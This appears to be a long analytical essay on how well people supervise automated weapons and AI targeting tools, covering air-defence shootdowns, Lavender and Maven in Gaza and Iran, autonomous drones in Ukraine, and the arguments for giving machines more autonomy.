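On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported that the crew had moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign the radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator took it for a hostile target, could not reach the command centre, and fired without the required approval.

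This unit's rules required the crew to hold fire if they lost communications and had no approval to shoot. The rule failed because a frightened operator with a working launcher could break it. A Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation in 2021, but blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open to airliners during a military alert. Fogarty had noted a similar lapse in 1988, when the control tower at Bandar Abbas failed to warn Flight 655 about the gunfight in its path.

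### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for an American carrier group in the Red Sea. Hours after the group struck the Houthis in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. Then, within about a minute, *Gettysburg* launched missiles at two American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

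The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the jets had been tagged as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's systems gave the crew little help. Link 16, the network on which American forces share the positions of their ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Because a helicopter was landing, the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the launches. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its own radar.

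All of this might have made the crew cautious, but they did not know that the IFF wasn't working. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a missile when the IFF is faulty. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the area for every enemy missile, and missiles never reply. If working IFF gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft, a silent contact is a missile about 83% of the time. If faulty IFF gets a reply from only half of them, the figure is about 17%, although a silent contact looks the same on the screen.

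The people who could have stopped the attack were slow to act. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Within seconds of the launch, it was probably too late to save the first jet, but a prompt order might have prevented the second shot.

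U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary of the findings, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had himself failed to assess the accumulated risk. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis.

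Investigators judged the captain's decision imprudent, and wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. Captain Justin Hodges handed over command about five weeks later. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents the handover as routine, and the Navy has kept any penalties secret.

Fogarty had applied a more lenient standard. He asked whether Rogers acted prudently on the information he used, which included false reports from his crew, and concluded that he did. If Fogarty had asked what information was available to Rogers, he would have had to include the correct altitude on the adviser's console. Official verdicts on whether an operator acted reasonably are therefore hard to compare. *Gettysburg*'s captain was judged more harshly even though his equipment was in much worse condition.

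### People who held their fire

Inquiries usually follow a disaster, so they rarely cover occasions when someone correctly doubted the machine. The most famous case was in 1983, when the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not believe the system's analysis and correctly treated it as a false alarm, as Coco recounts. Petrov later told interviewers that the system had shown only a few missiles and that he thought a real American attack would involve far more.

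Petrov had good reasons, independent of the machine, to doubt its warning. He was also better placed to act on that doubt than the crews in the other cases, because he was monitoring a warning system and no weapon would fire by itself if he hesitated. If he had been wrong, his superiors could still have ordered a response, whereas a Patriot crew that wrongly dismisses an anti-radiation missile may be dead within a minute.

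On the morning of the *Vincennes* shootdown, the frigate USS *Sides* was about 18 miles away and tracking the same airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for that regular service. They said they had reported this to an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The U.S. Department of Defense report does not indicate that the identification reached *Vincennes*.

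The crew of *Sides* is the nearest thing in these files to a control group. They watched the same aircraft as the crew of *Vincennes* during the same seven minutes, with the same intelligence warnings about Iranian fighters. But *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Its crew may have judged the aircraft more accurately because they were less frightened. If so, their success is a poor guide to how they would have done in Rogers's place.

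Holding fire can also be a mistake. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, the Navy told commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Every officer on *Vincennes* knew about *Stark*. In April 1988, USS *Wainwright* fired at an Iranian fighter that ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. Eleven weeks later, Rogers fired on an airliner because it showed the same signs.

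### Three kinds of cause

The cases involve three kinds of failure. People misread correct information, they failed to catch a machine's mistake, or their organisation had put them in a position where one of these errors was likely.

| Case and time to decide | Misreading by people | Machine error | Organisational failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988: 3 min 40 s, or under 1 min on Crist's count | Stray code attached to the airliner; climb reported as descent | None in the airliner's track, but the displays made mistakes easier | Weak air-warfare post; poor information about airline traffic |
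| Patriot and Tornado, 2003: about 1 min | No clear sign of one | Aircraft labelled as a missile; not caught | Automatic mode as the default; training by drill |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Airliner taken for a hostile target | Radar showed the wrong direction; not caught | Radar left misaligned; airspace left open |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Returning jets taken for missiles | Faulty IFF; crew on duty unaware | Little joint training; faults not passed on |
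| Petrov, 1983 | None | False missile warning; caught | No public inquiry |

A remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another. On *Vincennes*, the crew needed to look at the computer and be more sceptical of one another, and showing altitude on the large screens might have saved Flight 655. A clearer display of Patriot's classification would not have saved the Tornado, because the classification itself was wrong. More scepticism towards the computer would have been useful in that case.

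The categories also overlap. The radar near Tehran showed the wrong direction, but only because people had misaligned it, so its entry could equally go in the first column. The *Vincennes* case is similar, since a sailor misread a reply that the IFF equipment presented in a misleading way.

The last column has an entry for every shootdown, and hindsight may explain part of that. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find training that someone skipped or a warning that nobody passed on. We can't tell whether these lapses caused the accident without knowing how common they were among crews that had no accident. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the Navy says that the IFF problem extended well beyond *Gettysburg*. Yet of the four mishaps in the Navy's 2025 release, only the one involving *Gettysburg* was a case of a ship firing on friendly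 aircraft. The fault made such a mistake more likely, but most crews with the same equipment evidently avoided it.

No one can calculate an error rate from a handful of disasters. Fogarty's report has some of the other figures needed. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area controlled from Oman in a single week. Almost all encounters between warships and airliners must have ended harmlessly. But these totals do not show how often a crew or a computer made a mistake that someone else corrected in time, which we would need to know to judge human supervision.

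The organisations behind these findings also had conflicts of interest. The American military investigated its own ships, Iran investigated its own missile crew, and the public version of the *Gettysburg* report omits many of the conclusions. Data tapes reduce this problem for *Vincennes*, since they contradicted accounts from both the crew and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But the tapes do not show what the captain was looking at, because the system did not keep extractable data from his display.

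The *Gettysburg* investigation included one decision not to fire. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser's crew targeted a third jet that night but never launched a missile at it. Learning who or what prevented that launch could be as useful to the Navy as knowing why the crew fired at the other two jets.

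## What is reported from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown had the ship's data tapes. For the current wars, few official documents are public, and outsiders have mostly interviews, wreckage, and statements from armies and companies. Unlike anonymous sources, named witnesses risk their reputations if they are wrong. Manufacturers want to sell the weapons they describe.

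The reports from Gaza and Iran mainly concern *decision-support software*, which sorts intelligence and proposes targets for people to attack, whereas some drones in Ukraine reportedly choose what to hit. Someone who orders a strike on a computer's advice is at least formally in the loop, so the important question in Gaza and Iran is how well that person checked the advice.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Commanders decided how high a score made someone a target.

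One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They also said the army knew from reviewing several hundred names that about 10% of Lavender's choices were wrong. Some of the people wrongly chosen were police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, and others had a phone that a militant had once used.

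Checking whether each target is a woman would catch few of these mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, as in the earlier worked example, and that 10 of those 100 are women. A reviewer who notices every woman would stop 10 wrong strikes. The other 90 would go ahead however long the reviewer spent on the check, because those targets are men.

The army could probably have spent longer checking each name. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one analyst. At ten minutes each, it would take about 39 analysts four weeks. An air-defence crew has to decide quickly because a missile is approaching, but Abraham's sources described bombing people in their homes, often at night, so the army's time pressure came largely from how many targets commanders wanted.

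The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. In both accounts, software organises information about people and a person approves the attack. The accounts differ on whether the output served as a list of people to kill. They also differ on whether analysts really checked it, and a rule requiring checks doesn't show that they did.

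Later reporting supports the claim about speed better than the claim about errors. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed military records, and reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its safeguards and adopted an unproven, AI-assisted way of finding targets on a vast scale. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack of October 2023 but said it had followed the law. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as already observed but offers no evidence for it. The 20-second and 10% figures still depend on the word of anonymous officers, and +972 did not publish the sample behind the error rate.

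The 10% figure, even if accurate, includes only people whom Lavender wrongly marked as militants. The same officers said commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a strike could kill a target's neighbours even when Lavender had marked him correctly.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference. He said it combines radar signals, images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and suggests how to carry out the attack. A Washington Post report carried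 by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five unnamed people who said Israel also used Maven.

Maven included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and some of the preparation came before the war.

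Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said that people made the final decision on what to attack and when. He is a senior official speaking on the record, but the conduct in question is his own command's. His statement could still be true if people reviewed the targets very quickly.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

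The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2026 it had its own walls and entrance, and a playground visible from above. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws on a Bloomberg report that cites anonymous officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They said an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

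Official sources have given different accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that they blamed people working from old information. Gizmodo relates that other anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The staff had expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

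Both accounts can be true. The database was wrong before Maven drew on it, and staff may then have shown automation bias by assuming Maven would flag the error. If Maven had no function for detecting old intelligence, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was current.

Haste may also have contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the officials' view that the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets. Preparation that took staff hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

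But the wrong entry had stayed in the database for about seven years, and for most of that time nobody was rushed. A reviewer with a whole day and the same database might also have approved the school as a target. Semafor notes that the reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the entry without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones. Assigning someone to map where civilians were would probably have done more good than giving the staff who approved the target an extra hour.

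The main public official document is a September report by a UN fact-finding mission. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking the school recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. American officials have said that their operations follow the law, and President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It therefore presumably had no access to American targeting records.

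The mission and the officials Bloomberg cited also describe the bad intelligence differently. According to the mission, the Americans had information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials blamed an outdated classification of the building. Both may have played a part, but a reviewer would have had to check whether the commander was there in the first case, and whether the site was still a base in the second.

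The public evidence doesn't establish that AI put the school on the target list, as the Indian newspaper also cautions. It also doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing that target. The mission's legal finding doesn't depend on either fact, because it is based on the failure to verify the target.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that became public in 2024 on how accurately Maven identifies objects. Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures compare Maven with people working separately, so they don't show how well a person catches Maven's mistakes. They also measure object recognition, whereas the problem at Minab was an outdated label on a building that was easy to find.

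After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. An anonymous person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. NDTV reports that targeting experts suggest an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have saved the school, because it would have used evidence from outside the faulty database.

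### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's own decision-support platform, Avengers, can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, and that people then validate the targets. It also questions when such validation becomes a fiction. The volume alone does not settle this, because how carefully people check depends on staffing. Checking 12,000 targets for two minutes each takes 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people, which Ukraine could supply. At ten minutes each, it would need fifty people. The article gives no staffing figures.

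The weapons themselves divide the choices between operator and software in different ways:

| Weapon or attack | The operator chose | The software chose | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika, swarm software from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering | The area and each target | The route to the area | The company; a serving operator known by a call sign |
| Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm's system of one scout and two bombers | The target, using the scout | How the bombers attacked it | Press reports and the company |
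| Ukrainian drone that lost its link, November 2025 | A probable tank | The final approach | An academic's survey |
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | An area, with orders to attack everything in it | Each target, reportedly | A named drone maker |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | The mission | The target, or perhaps only the final approach | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A gas station | The object to hit there | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |

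Pasika and Swarmer leave the choice of target to a person and mainly reduce the work of flying the drones. Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. Pasika's drones fly to an area and circle until the operator sends them at a target. A serving operator who goes by "Samosud" says this has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop. His account is useful evidence of what the system does in combat, but he gives no count of wrong targets.

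Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with three drones under one operator, and the company says it has tested up to 25. Both numbers are far smaller than the hundred robots at Fort Campbell. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because it is hard to build radio networks that let so many drones share data. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front in March 2026, but it is not clear that these flew as a swarm.

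Coordination between drones can also spread a mistake. The V2U's wings come in different colours so that each drone can recognise its place in the order of attack. If the first misses, the second takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move out of turn and lead the drones behind it to follow. An operator who approved the original plan may not have approved what the group is now doing.

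*Terminal guidance* means software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe describes the November 2025 case in Salon. An operator selected what was probably a Russian tank, the radio link failed, and the drone finished the attack alone. One Ukrainian module can track a target over the final 500 metres. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, that takes 20 seconds, during which nobody can call the drone off.

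### Attacks without a person choosing the target

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made the boldest claim. He told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line with instructions to attack whatever they found. Nobody had a connection to them or could see their video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in a passage that Tom's Hardware quotes. People flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

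Kokhanovskyy is a named source with inside knowledge, but he also wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which raises doubts about whether they selected targets independently. Even on Kokhanovskyy's account, the test is little evidence of how well the software can tell people apart. The drones were ordered to attack everything in an area, so the software didn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and whoever drew the boundary made that judgement for everyone inside.

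Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had also struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets. He did not say when the strikes took place.

The evidence on Russian drones is mostly wreckage, which other people can examine. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer, suitable for processing images, in recovered V2U drones. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports Ukrainian military intelligence's assessment that the V2U selects targets and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. United24 Media quotes another Ukrainian source describing the vision system more modestly, as a self-guiding warhead.

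Examining the computer alone cannot settle that disagreement, because the same hardware can navigate, follow a target that a person chose, or search for a new one. Variants of the V2U recovered in late 2025 provide better evidence about supervision. They had no external communications system, so no one could have stopped them in flight, whatever their software was doing.

The Institute for the Study of War notes that Western experts had similar doubts about Russia's Lancet-3 in 2024 and also questioned how reliably it recognised objects.

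The evidence is stronger for the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a gas station. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times' investigation. The drone was one of about six, which carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Ukrainian experts said that the unencrypted memory of the drone's computer held pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

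Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But the photographs show modules from two other drones. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them for information about that drone.

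The operators sent the drone to the gas station, where the software apparently picked out propane tanks. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The software may therefore have recognised its target correctly but flown badly. An operator with live video might have steered around the building, but the drone would then have hit propane tanks at a gas station with people nearby. To protect those people, a supervisor would have had to call off the attack that the operators had planned.

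### Losing the link or the operator

When jamming cuts the video link, even a well-trained operator cannot supervise the weapon. Suppose a skilled operator would catch 90% of wrong targets with a working link, but the link lasts until the final moments in only 40% of attacks. That operator would catch 36% of wrong targets overall. A mediocre operator who catches 60% with a link that never fails would do much better.

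Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when a drone's link to its operator is jammed, there may be no way to verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. The operator then can't learn from mistakes, and an investigator has no recording to examine.

Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia developed these drones alongside machine vision, probably to gain an advantage without waiting for the machine-vision software to mature. The cable lets the operator keep watching and change course, but it limits how far away the operator can be.

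Distance matters because the enemy targets operators. Since 2024, Russia's Rubicon unit has attacked Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front, and one unnamed brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. This is an extreme case. If a unit with ten operators and ten drones lost seven operators but kept every drone flying, the remaining three would each have three or four drones instead of one. In the earlier queueing example, that increase raised the share of reviews finishing too late from 29% to between 47% and 61%. Replacements would also need time to learn the job.

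The unit could fly fewer drones, but an army under attack will be reluctant to do so. Ukrainian front-line units are often at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. Fedorov aimed first to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually to make the drones fully autonomous. Moving operators to the rear makes them safer, and they can still supervise the drones if the longer communications link holds.

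### Why error rates remain unknown

Interviews and wreckage are reasonably good evidence of what armies do and how fast. Several officials have described target preparation shrinking from hours to minutes, and a drone with no antenna clearly had no supervisor in flight. Mistakes are much harder for outsiders to count.

The number of wrong strikes doesn't show how well human review works. Suppose that in one army the software proposes 100 wrong targets and reviewers reject 60, while in another it proposes 40 and reviewers approve them all. Both armies carry out 40 wrong strikes, so a journalist who counted them could not tell that review helped greatly in the first army and not at all in the second. The rejected targets appear only in military records, as do the valid attacks that reviewers stopped by mistake.

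Outsiders hear mostly about disasters, as with the shootdown inquiries. Minab shows that the American process could fail catastrophically, but it doesn't show whether the process failed once in 5,500 targets or hundreds of times.

An army could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by taking a random sample of the targets they had approved and rejected, and giving it to a second team with more time and separate sources of information. The check on Lavender that officers described to Abraham measured how often the machine was wrong about a person, but not how many of those mistakes an officer with 20 seconds would have caught.

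## The argument that human limits favour more autonomy

When operators miss a machine's mistakes because they are hurried, tired or used to its being right, the obvious response is to help them do better. Some engineers, lawyers and former officials would rather take them out of the individual attack. Their argument has five steps:

1. People in combat often attack the wrong target because they misperceive, tire, panic or want revenge.
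2. Training can't remove these failings.
3. Engineers can build a machine that attacks the wrong target less often under the same conditions.
4. Making a person approve or watch that machine's attacks does more harm than good.
5. Armed forces should fight in whatever way wrongly harms the fewest people.

If all five are true, an armed force that has such a machine should let it attack on its own. Heller thinks the law would even require this. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and he reads it as obliging a state to use an autonomous weapon if that would reduce civilian casualties.

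### Real soldiers and ideal ones

The roboticist Arkin (2010) makes an early version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He points out that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It could also carry better sensors than a soldier and combine more information before firing. It would feel no anger, and it wouldn't have to distort new facts to fit an existing belief, as investigators suspected the *Vincennes* crew of doing. A robot working alongside soldiers might also deter crimes by reporting them. Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He acknowledges in a later essay that the US Army Research Office funded part of his work.

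Heller says that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he meant to do, and that no army has such people. Human Rights Watch had imagined a soldier who comes across children playing with toy guns, recognises their mother's fear and understands that nobody is threatening him. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. The boys are fifteen, there is fighting all around, and the soldier may well shoot.

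### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about how soldiers behave is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, known as MHAT-IV after the mental health advisory team that produced it. The team surveyed soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq about their mental health and battlefield ethics. Arkin lists twelve findings, including these:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
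| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. People with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating someone as those with low levels.

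These numbers are alarming, but they are hard to use in an argument about weapons. Arkin gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the exact wording of the questions, so a reader can't work out a margin of error or tell whether "did not agree" includes the undecided. The 10% figure depends on people admitting to misconduct, so it is probably too low. The answers about attitudes could be wrong in either direction, and a soldier who gives a harsh answer may never act on it. Anger may have caused the mistreatment, or hard fighting may have caused both the anger and the mistreatment.

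None of the twelve findings measures how often someone shot the wrong person. Heller cites one estimate that such misidentification caused 50% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A robot without anger would prevent few of those deaths unless it was also better than soldiers at recognising people.

### Evidence that people misidentify targets

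Heller gives more direct evidence on this. In one study, trained officers from a ship's air-defence team judged incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. In other experiments, Patriot operators reached different answers from the same information depending on the order in which it arrived. When researchers made police officers anxious, the officers' rate of wrong decisions nearly doubled, to almost 20%.

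One of his examples is about obedience as much as perception. In a study of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. A machine given the same order would presumably have fired too, unless someone had programmed it not to.

Heller also argues that training is unlikely to help much. Reviews for the American and Canadian armed forces found that warning people about their biases, or giving them feedback, had little reliable effect. Heller is probably right about general lectures on bias, but the claim is too broad to cover all training. The earlier experiments with simulated shooting and with West Point cadets suggest that some kinds of training can make people less fallible, though they will still make mistakes.

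### Does a bad monitor imply a good machine?

Showing that people make mistakes doesn't show how a machine would do on the same targets. Heller objects to comparing real machines with ideal people, but he compares real people with future machines when he says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. Arkin is more guarded, and lists "daunting problems" still to solve. They include the one the rest of the argument depends on, which is developing software that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people can.

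Image recognition has improved enormously since Arkin wrote, but few figures have been published on its accuracy in weapons. Heller cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Those goods were not disguised, as military targets may be.

Even if that accuracy carried over to a battlefield, many of the system's targets could be wrong. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, ten of whom are fighters, and misclassifies 5.2% of each group. It will mark nine or ten fighters and about 52 civilians as targets, so more than four in five of its targets will be civilians. Heller criticises soldiers for ignoring this sort of arithmetic, and readers make the same mistake if they take 94.78% accuracy to mean that few targets would be wrong.

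The Pentagon's figures for Maven come from more realistic material and show human analysts doing better than the software, though the software has probably improved since the figures became public in 2024. The Ukrainian test described in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) gives no useful error rate, because the drones were set to destroy anything in the area. No armed force appears to have published how often a weapon that picks its own targets picks the wrong ones. Without such figures, outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's objection that current AI is too unreliable for these weapons.

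### Why David Omand changed his mind

In 2014 a commission on drones chaired by Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on land in compliance with the Geneva Conventions. In June 2026 Omand told an audience at the Cheltenham Science Festival that advances in AI had changed his mind. Engelsberg Ideas published an adaptation of his remarks as *Drone warfare with a moral code*.

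Omand argues that a person deciding whether to attack weighs military gain against civilian harm, and confidence against the time available. In his view, a trained AI system should be able to do the same, using weights that commanders set in advance. The system could log those weights so that investigators could later hold the commander who chose them to account, whereas a person deciding in three seconds under fire leaves no such record. He expects such systems to make fewer errors overall, though he thinks a crowded city is much harder for them than the open sea.

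A simple rule shows what the log would and wouldn't reveal. Let *p* be the software's confidence that a target is military, *V* the value of hitting a military target, *C* the expected number of civilian deaths, and *w* the weight the commander gives to each one. The weapon attacks if

p × V > w × C.

With *p* = 0.9, *V* = 10 and *C* = 2, the weapon attacks if the commander has set *w* at 4, because 9 is more than 8, and holds fire if *w* is 5. An investigator can see and criticise the commander's choice of *w*. But suppose only 70% of the targets the software rates at 0.9 are really military. With the correct *p* of 0.7, the left side would be 7, and the weapon should have held fire even with *w* at 4. The log would still show 0.9, so to discover the error someone would have to check many of the software's ratings against what the targets turned out to be.

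Omand also says that Russia and China have already fielded weapons with no person in the loop, and that a warship facing a swarm of drones would have only seconds to respond. The crew would have no time to think, which would be a reason to let the ship's weapons fire by themselves even if they made more mistakes than a person who did have time. This is a good argument for autonomy in defending ships, but a much weaker one for autonomy in attacks that a commander could postpone until the next day.

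### The power to fire and the power to stop

Most of the evidence about panic, anger and exhaustion concerns people who fire when they shouldn't. This is a reason to be careful about who can start an attack, but it has little bearing on who should be able to stop one. An operator who can only approve or block targets that the machine has picked can't add a wrong target to the list, even when frightened or angry.

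Automation bias is therefore a weak reason for removing the operator. An operator who approves everything prevents no errors, but the machine would have made the same attacks without him. In the earlier worked example, even an operator who caught 20% of the machine's errors reduced the number of wrong strikes. A useless operator does harm mainly if commanders rely on him, for instance by accepting a less accurate machine because they expect him to catch its errors.

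Heller's argument is stronger on the opposite failing, which he calls undertrust. An operator who wrongly blocks an interceptor may get people killed, and an air-defence battery may not have time to wait for any operator. So the case for removing people is stronger when a missed shot would lead to immediate deaths than when it would only cause a delay.

### Fewer errors per attack, but more attacks

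A lower error rate reduces wrongful deaths only if the number of attacks doesn't rise enough to offset it. A team that attacks 100 targets and gets 10% wrong makes ten wrong attacks. If software cuts the error rate to 2% but lets the same team attack 1,000 targets, the team makes twenty. Increases of this size are at least an ambition. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025), from Queen Mary University of London, mentions an American think tank's estimate that an AI targeting system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The article argues that such systems can erode moral restraint instead of making war more humane.

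Heller also accepts that replacing soldiers with machines would make it easier for democratic governments to start a war, because fewer soldiers would die. He calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics have understated it, because weapons that kill fewer civilians would also make war easier to accept. He replies that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. That is true, but it does little for people whose country is attacked because war has become easier to start.

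### One fault in every weapon

A soldier's mistake is usually limited to that soldier, but a software fault is present in every weapon that runs the software and can produce the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur.

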